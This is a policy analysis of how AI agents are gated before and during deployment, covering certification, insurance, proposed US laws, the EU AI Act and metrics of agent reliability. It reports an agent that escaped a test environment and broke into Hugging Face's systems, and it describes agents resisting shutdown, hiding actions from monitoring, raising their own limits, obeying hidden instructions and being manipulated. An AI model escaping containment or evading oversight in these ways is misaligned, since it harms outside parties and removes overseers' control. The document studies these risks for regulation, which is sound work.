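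According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that helped develop AIUC-1, certification begins with AIUC helping the applicant fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the system with hostile scenarios based on real threats, such as hidden instructions and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence. Sensiba (2026), one such firm, says this includes production code, configuration and logs. The certificate lasts twelve months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months.

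| Document | What it applies to | Outside check | Tiers of agent | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | Agents' identity and access | None | None; companies adjust to the risk | None |
| Singapore's framework | An organisation's use of agents | None | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Accredited certifier | None | None |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or product | AIUC's tests and an auditor | None; the agent's capabilities affect which requirements apply | Intervals for repeat tests, but no pass mark in CompliancePoint's list |

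AIUC-1's requirement on tool calls, which myctrl.tools reproduces, illustrates the last column. The company must appoint qualified outside assessors, have them test at least every quarter, and document the scope, results and any remedial action. A report would meet that description whether the agent made an unauthorised call in 4% of tests or in 0.1%. There is good reason not to set a single maximum rate in a general standard, because agents' uses differ so much. A standard for refund agents alone could set one if retailers first agreed on what counts as a wrong refund.

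### A certificate for how independently an agent acts

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would supply the tiers that these documents lack. A certificate would state the highest of the paper's five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and setting. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit AI tester such as METR, or a company.

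To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

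Suppose the developer of the refund agent wants a certificate for level 4, where a person approves consequential actions. The tests might include a customer who claims that a manager has already agreed, or an approval system that takes an hour to respond. An agent that pays without waiting for approval is acting at level 5 and should fail. The agent's technical description would include the certificate, where other agents could read it. A payments agent from another company could then refuse requests from any agent certified above level 4.

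Feng and colleagues say a certificate could become invalid if, for example, an agent gains a tool that can alter a database or moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to repeat the certification procedure, though the issuer could speed it up after a minor change. AIUC-1 is more lenient, because it lets a company decide which changes need formal approval and allows three months between outside tests. If the provider updates the agent's model the day after a test, an agent that now behaves worse could keep its certificate until the next test. Even under the stricter rule, a developer can't renew a certificate after an update it doesn't know about.

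An autonomy certificate would also not measure the quality of the agent's work. An agent can ask a clerk about every refund and still get most of them wrong. A lower autonomy level doesn't guarantee lower risk either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click. The reassurance a level 4 certificate offers therefore depends on how carefully the clerks check what they approve.

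### How a voluntary standard gains force

Large buyers can refuse to buy an agent without a certificate. The Observer article urges the biggest deployers to agree on minimum terms for their suppliers, within the limits of antitrust law. These would include independent test results relevant to the intended use, access to evidence after an incident, correction of failed controls, and the right to suspend the agent until they are fixed. Smaller buyers would benefit because vendors would build to the same terms for everyone. PACT AI, a group launched in summer 2026 to promote independent verification, already brings together deployers and insurers, and its members include the US National Retail Federation. The group's value depends on whether its members adopt common requirements.

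Insurance can give a vendor a reason to buy safeguards even when no law requires them. The hypothetical start-up with $10 million in assets had little reason to buy its $200,000 safeguard. Suppose its main customer insists on insurance for the full $100 million in damage that its agent has a 1% chance of causing. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 million without the safeguard and $500,000 with it. The $500,000 saving is more than the safeguard's price, so the start-up should buy it. This works only if the customer demands cover for harm to other people as well as to itself, and if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. A standard with an outside audit helps the insurer check.

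Insurers have begun to link coverage to certification. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, became the first company with a policy tied to an AIUC-1 certificate, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile scenarios, and AIUC says these tests provide the risk data that insurers need.

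People who expect insurance to spread good practice often cite multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. According to the Observer article, cyber insurers made it a condition of coverage and renewal, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. The article gives no figures, and the insurers' effect is hard to isolate because ransomware also gave companies a reason to secure their logins, and New York's financial regulator had included multi-factor authentication in its 2017 rules. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, that insurance had done less for security than policymakers hoped. But many insurers were only then tightening their terms, so the study can't show what the stricter terms achieved.

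An insurer also has to check that its conditions are met. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only for the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers had relied on a signed form and learned of the problem after the attack. AIUC-1 improves on this by requiring tests and an audit before the insurance starts. But an agent's compliance with a refund policy is harder to check than whether a login requires a second proof of identity, which an insurer can establish fairly easily, because the agent's compliance is a matter of degree and can change with the next model.

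### What a certificate leaves out

A retailer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could follow all its procedures and still approve an agent that gets a third of its refunds wrong, if the retailer's own policy allowed that error rate. AIUC-1's tests make it harder to pass on paperwork alone, but they cover only part of the standard. Of the 49 requirements CompliancePoint lists, five call for outside tests every three months, and most of the others concern safeguards, monitoring and documents. The security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

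Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. This matters most for platforms. ElevenLabs' customers run more than three million voice agents, and 5,000 simulations can't have covered each customer's instructions, tools and data. In Bousetouane's tests, one model went from failing half the time to almost never failing when its setup improved, which suggests that much could depend on those details. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which configuration the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

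Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC does so many jobs. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps applicants prepare for the tests. The vendor chooses the auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

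AIUC's founders answer that they lose money when certified agents fail. That is a real incentive to be strict, but it weakens as other companies bear more of each loss, and "leading insurers" offer the cover, according to AIUC's own announcement. ISO certification separates the roles more clearly. Independent accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, who may not consult on the management systems they certify.

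AIUC has started to involve an established professional body, the American accountants' organisation AICPA, which governs SOC 2, a common audit of software vendors' controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. That may bring in the accounting profession's rules on independence. However, in its announcement two weeks later, Sensiba still called AIUC the accrediting body, and AIUC had itself observed the audit that earned Sensiba full accreditation.

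### Who writes the standard and who can ignore it

NIST wants industry to lead on agent standards, and the consortium behind AIUC-1 includes more than 60 security leaders from large companies. They know what goes wrong in practice, but they also work for companies that can absorb the cost of compliance. If certification cost a hypothetical $100,000 a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of a start-up with $2 million in sales and 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion. Matching the requirements to the agent, as AIUC-1 does, eases the burden on firms with simple agents but not on a small firm with a complex one.

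Frontier developers face the same suspicion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Large companies could also agree on requirements that are too easy, which would save them money and still give them a certificate to show customers. An open consultation like NIST's makes either outcome harder, as long as small firms and consumer groups have the staff to take part.

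A voluntary standard cannot compel the firms that most need it. Certification benefits vendors with good controls, but a vendor with poor controls can avoid a test that would expose them. Once most good vendors are certified, business customers may treat a missing certificate as a warning. But a retailer that builds its own refund agent has no business customers to ask for a certificate. Its shoppers choose it for its prices and may not know that an agent handles refunds.

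A regulator could make the standard binding on such a retailer, and so could a private company with enough leverage. Since 2004 the big card networks have had a common data-security standard, PCI DSS, which they impose through the banks that process merchants' payments. A merchant that refuses to comply risks fees and eventually losing the ability to take cards. The networks could set a similar condition for any agent that issues card refunds. They would have much less reason to care about an agent that gives one customer another's address, because that mistake costs them nothing.

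## The case for gates required by law

When a retailer's agent shows one customer another's address, most of the harm falls on the person whose address leaked, who had no say in how the retailer tested its agent. Supporters of legally required gates start from the fact that the company setting the threshold bears only part of the harm when the threshold is too low.

### Harm to outsiders and the price of waiting

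Contracts, certificates and insurance mostly protect the people who negotiate them. Hugging Face had negotiated none of these when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into its systems. No purchasing standard would have given Hugging Face a say in that test. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agent used two of OpenAI's models, including an internal prototype, and that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was, and five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own.

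Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that tests for longer can lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers have each finished a model, and another month of testing would cost each $10 million. The testing would prevent $60 million of expected damage per model, but only $5 million of that would have fallen on the developer. A developer that waits while its rival releases also loses $40 million of business to the rival. The table shows what one developer gains or loses, compared with both releasing immediately.

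| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | −$5 million | −$45 million |
| Developer releases at once | +$40 million | $0 |

The developer is $45 million better off releasing at once whatever the rival does, so both release. If a law makes both wait, neither takes customers from the other. Each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had released, but outsiders avoid $110 million of expected damage.

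In this example, a law removes the $40 million penalty for waiting alone, but each developer still has a reason to oppose it because most of the benefit goes to other people. If the testing saved each developer $15 million of its own losses, both would gain from waiting together, but either would lose money by waiting alone. That may be why some developers ask for regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September he said Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of his plan to slow development needed coordination across the industry and between governments, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

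Competition is a weaker argument for requiring deployers to use gates by law. A retailer that spends another month testing its refund agent has to pay its clerks for that month, but few shoppers will leave because a person still approves refunds. The case for regulating the retailer's gate therefore depends mainly on the harm the agent might do to customers.

### Cost, delay and rules that age

Opponents answer that compulsory gates would also do harm. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, so the leading bills in Congress exempt them. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting small companies works as long as only large ones can build very dangerous models. If training becomes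 much cheaper, the exemption will cover companies that the law should regulate.

Delay is harder to avoid. A developer with four major releases a year would spend 120 days in review if each review took 30 days, and 240 days if each took 60, unless the reviews overlapped with its own tests. Delay can also make people less safe. A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who would have to wait for the review too. A law could reduce this problem by letting selected defenders use the model during the review.

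Some opponents fear that American rules would help China. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, which he considers critical to global competition. The fear about China is a serious reply to the argument from competition, because a law removes the disadvantage of waiting only among the companies it binds. A rule for everyone who sells in the United States would apply to a Chinese developer's sales there but not in Brazil. How much that matters depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead, since a 30-day review would use up most of a six-week lead but only a small part of a one-year lead.

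Opponents of gates required by law can point to the EU's AI Act as a good example of a law that has aged. It entered into force in August 2024, before companies used agents widely. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that it rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: that one can tell at deployment where a system begins and ends, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear.

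Supporters reply that a statute can impose a general duty and leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review their minimum requirements every year, but would let them only raise the size thresholds for coverage. They could exempt a harmless model but couldn't extend the law to a dangerous one trained with too little computing power to be covered.

### When the government examines the model

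The American AI Security Act comes closest to a government-run gate. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Before first releasing a covered model, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A substantial modification to the model would require another review.

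The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

That default protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also makes the gate depend on staffing. If the NSA could review two models at a time, each review took 30 days, and five models arrived together, it would finish four by day 60 and the fifth could be released unreviewed. Under a similar default in American merger law, companies may complete a merger after a waiting period unless the authorities act. But a court can break up a merged company later, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on the internet.

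Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. This is persuasive for weapons, where the tests may be secret, but it has little bearing on ordinary agents. For example, a model could pass the NSA's review and still follow a hidden instruction to refund someone else's purchase.

A draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would give the government broader power. It would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, notes that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and had published no text by mid-September.

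The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July with Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the government intervene after something has gone wrong. A company would have to be able to stop its system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. This requirement would apply to companies that offer other people an AI system trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

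The company would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. An incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It could also be a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill sets no minimum damage for these. Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

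The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to court. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

The attack on Hugging Face exposes a gap in both House bills. The NSA would review models before release, but OpenAI hadn't released the prototype. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover an attack that began in a test. A law that applies only at release or commercial use doesn't cover harm a model causes while its developer is still evaluating it.

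### When the law sets a duty and private bodies verify it

The FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would leave most of the checking to private organisations. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deploys the model, and would report serious safety incidents.
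- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor each year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess whether the developer controls its risks adequately.

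The framework resembles the internal policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. The developer would still set its own risk thresholds and decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but the bill would add outside oversight. Officials would set minimum requirements for the framework, the auditor would check whether the developer followed it, and the verification organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough. The verification organisation could see unredacted records at any time. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer hadn't acted.

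The verifier would apply an unusual standard from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, fifty times its cost. But the benefits already outweigh the risk, so the definition alone wouldn't require the safeguard. The more valuable a model is, the more danger this test allows. Officials could correct that through their minimum requirements, and a better definition would require each further precaution that is worth its cost.

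A verifier couldn't stop a release itself. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Breaching the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most other breaches, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

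The bill covers internal use, so it would apply to more of what happened in July than the other two would. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape as a loss of control. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The new office that would license verifiers may struggle, because it would have to produce its main regulations within 180 days while also receiving audits, frameworks and incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving the office so many duties and so little support. Until the office had licensed enough verifiers, the largest developers couldn't meet their central duty.

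States have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a risk framework and to report on new models and serious incidents, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) calls the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. An annual audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own gate, but perhaps months after the release.

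A California bill would also have rewarded verification without requiring it. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the claimant would have had to prove otherwise. The penalty for failing would have been the loss of the certificate and the presumption. Because the bill covered applications, the vendor of a refund agent could have applied.

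AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. This reform is modest, but requiring audits does little good if anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. In July 2026, Trahan's office named state laws that the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules would target, and neither bill was among them. Both bills are useful as designs, whatever happened to them when California's two-year session ended that August.

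### What the EU AI Act requires of agents

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law that applies to agents, although the word "agent" does not appear in it. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product or safety component covered by certain EU product laws, or if it is intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and access to essential services. The same agent software may therefore be high-risk when used to rank job applicants but not when used to recommend shoes.

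That makes the provider's stated purpose important. A vendor could try to avoid the rules by advertising a general assistant and forbidding sensitive uses in its terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would stop this from working. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if those materials suggested that such uses were feasible.

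A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. In most of the eight areas the provider does this check itself. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. The conformity assessment is a deployment gate, but the Act sets no minimum score for passing it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions.

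Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy is a good measure for agents. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no correct answer to measure it against. They also describe an agent that ran an office vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An average score would not have revealed that its failures were uneven and that users could easily manipulate it. The Act's requirement of robustness, meaning resilience to errors and to other people's behaviour, is closer to what matters for agents.

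None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for products.

Separate rules in the Act already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect public safety or society across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Developers may use another method, but those that follow the code are presumed to comply with the law.

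The Code contains the most demanding developer's gate that has legal weight. Developers must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test models with the tools and supporting software an agent would use. They then compare the results with risk tiers they have set, leaving a margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But when testing, developers can't anticipate what each deployer will connect to the model, so Gardhouse and colleagues argue that risk management has to continue during deployment.

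### China and other countries

China already requires some checks before launch. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, providers of services offered to the public that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with regulators. These rules could apply to a public-facing agent, but they cover generative AI in general and don't address what an agent may do with a payment tool.

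The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment. That count includes policies and standards as well as statutes, so it doesn't show whether China or any other country has a binding rule written specifically for agents, though it suggests such rules would be unusual.

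### What binds whom in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Covers | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence of failure or breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | House bill | Developers of foundation models that regulations would specify | First release or substantial modification | NSA | No release until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
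| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Companies earning $500 million or more from a system that took over $100 million of computing to train | Standing duty to keep a shutdown capability; orders follow an incident | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million under the emergency provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones | Release, incidents, annual audits and continuing verification | Developer; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
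| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | New model or serious incident | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Sale or use of the system | Usually the provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Release, then throughout the model's life | Developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

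The federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but AP finds no consensus yet on which ideas could be included in a final law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes.

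Almost every row concerns the developer of a large model, because lawmakers are concerned about harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, that depend heavily on what the model can do. But much of the everyday damage an agent can cause depends on its permissions, which a deployer chooses long after the model has passed its gate.

### The refund agent under these laws

Suppose the retailer wants to remove its clerks and let the agent issue refunds alone. No measure in the table would stop it in December 2026. SB 53 applies to the model's developer. In Europe, refunds for missing parcels are outside the eight sensitive areas, so the agent wouldn't be high-risk even if the duties for high-risk systems had already started. The Act would still require that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, but the retailer could comply by adding a line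 of text above the chat window.

Passing the federal bills would change little. The NSA would examine the underlying model for weapons and cyber risks, and the FRONTIER Act's verifier would examine the model's developer, but neither would check whether the agent can pay out money without approval. CFO Dive reports that Lieu presents his bill as a response to AI that takes actions, including financial transactions. But the retailer earns its money from selling goods, so it would almost certainly fall below the $500 million threshold for AI revenue.

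The Kill Switch Act could still affect the retailer indirectly. If the government ordered the developer to shut down the model, the refund agent would stop working too. The developer would have to notify its users as far as practicable, but the retailer would need its own fallback, such as clerks who still know how to process refunds. The agent itself could also cause a reportable incident. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that changes its operating rules without authorisation, which could describe an agent that raises its own refund limit from $50 to $60. The bill requires a proportionate response, so a shutdown over a $10 increase would be hard to defend.

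In Europe, the system would become high-risk if the retailer also let the agent assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because that use falls within essential services. A retailer that adapted a general customer-service agent in this way would legally become the provider. The original vendor would have to supply technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting its system for high-risk uses. From December 2027 the retailer would need a conformity assessment and effective human oversight, though the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

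Some other bills do concern agents in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act aims to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents in their own networks, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would have NIST write standards for using agents securely. Such standards might call for the retailer to limit the agent's credentials. The same survey describes the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by agents. A wrong refund isn't hacking, so neither bill would help the customer.

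Ordinary law can already hold a company responsible for its AI agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. But the passenger had to bring a case after losing money, and nothing in the decision required the airline to test its chatbot before deploying it.

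A state could require such a test. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would restrict states' rules for AI developers but leave states free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI. A state could, for example, make retailers hold every refund above $100 until a person approves it. If it instead let agents act alone once they made few enough mistakes, it would have to decide how many mistakes to allow and how retailers should count them.

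## Whether an agent's readiness can be measured well enough for a rule

A state that lets refund agents act alone once they make few enough mistakes has to measure those mistakes. If the limit is one wrong refund in 1,000, one laboratory might find that an agent makes one in 2,000, while another finds that the same agent makes three in 1,000. Whether the retailer is breaking the law would then depend on which laboratory it hired. A legal threshold therefore needs a measurement that different testers can reproduce. The measurement must also predict how the agent behaves with real customers, or the law will impose costs without preventing many wrong refunds.

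A company's internal gate can work with rougher measurements than a legal one. Engineers who distrust a result can read the transcripts, run more tests or have a clerk keep checking the agent's work, and no regulator fines them if they misjudge it. The worse the measurements are, the stronger the case for letting companies set their own thresholds. Supporters of legal gates have to show either that the measurements are good enough or that a law can work without them.

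### What reliability consists of

Most tests of agents produce one number, the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead splits reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeats each task and compares the runs |
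| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Compares success with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asks the agent how confident it is and checks the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Looks for broken constraints and weighs how serious they are |

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which it completes the task. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four in five give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, because the metric by design measures consistency separately from capability. Robustness is the ratio of two success rates, so an agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests scores 0.75.

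Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong refunds, so it has no discrimination, and the retailer can't use it to choose which refunds a clerk should check. (The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.)

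Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customers asking for refunds and booking changes. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each and made tools fail at random. Across these releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents mostly coped with tool failures, but many still had trouble with reworded requests. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved only on τ-bench. The newest models broke fewer constraints, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

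These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the violations. The study predates GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues think the metrics could give regulators concrete criteria, but they warn that companies could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures. The metrics are still changing. Outside readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency formula in an earlier version of the paper, and any regulation that had adopted that formula would have included the mistake.

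### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers sometimes report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. A deployer usually cares more about pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all $k$. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, these are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@k) and a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^k). Pass@k is relevant to a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep one that works, but pass^k is more relevant to the retailer because each refund has to be correct.

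*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) estimates pass^k from $n$ runs with $c$ successes as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. The retailer's 45 correct drafts in 50 runs give an estimate of 58% for $k=5$.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose one agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always gets the tenth wrong, while another is right 90% of the time on every kind. If all ten kinds are equally common, both average 90%, but pass^5 is 90% for the first and 59% for the second. The first agent is easier to control, because the retailer can send the tenth kind of request to a clerk.

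Inconsistency also helps fraudsters, who can keep trying. If an agent wrongly accepts 2% of false claims, independently each time, someone who submits 50 has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. Testing each false claim only once would probably miss this.

Few benchmarks provide the data for any of these calculations. Angelidis and colleagues examined twelve benchmarks for agents that analyse satellite images and maps, and found that none measured calibration and only one used repeated runs. In the benchmark with repeated runs, some models ranked next to each other differed by less than the variation between runs of the same model. A legal threshold that fell between two such models would separate them partly by chance.

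### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds go wrong, the retailer therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

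This test would fail many agents that meet the standard. An agent that errs once in 2,000 refunds has half the error rate the rule allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. To have a 75% chance of passing, an agent would need a true error rate of about 1 in 10,000. A regulator could let more good agents through by using a much longer test that allows a few failures.

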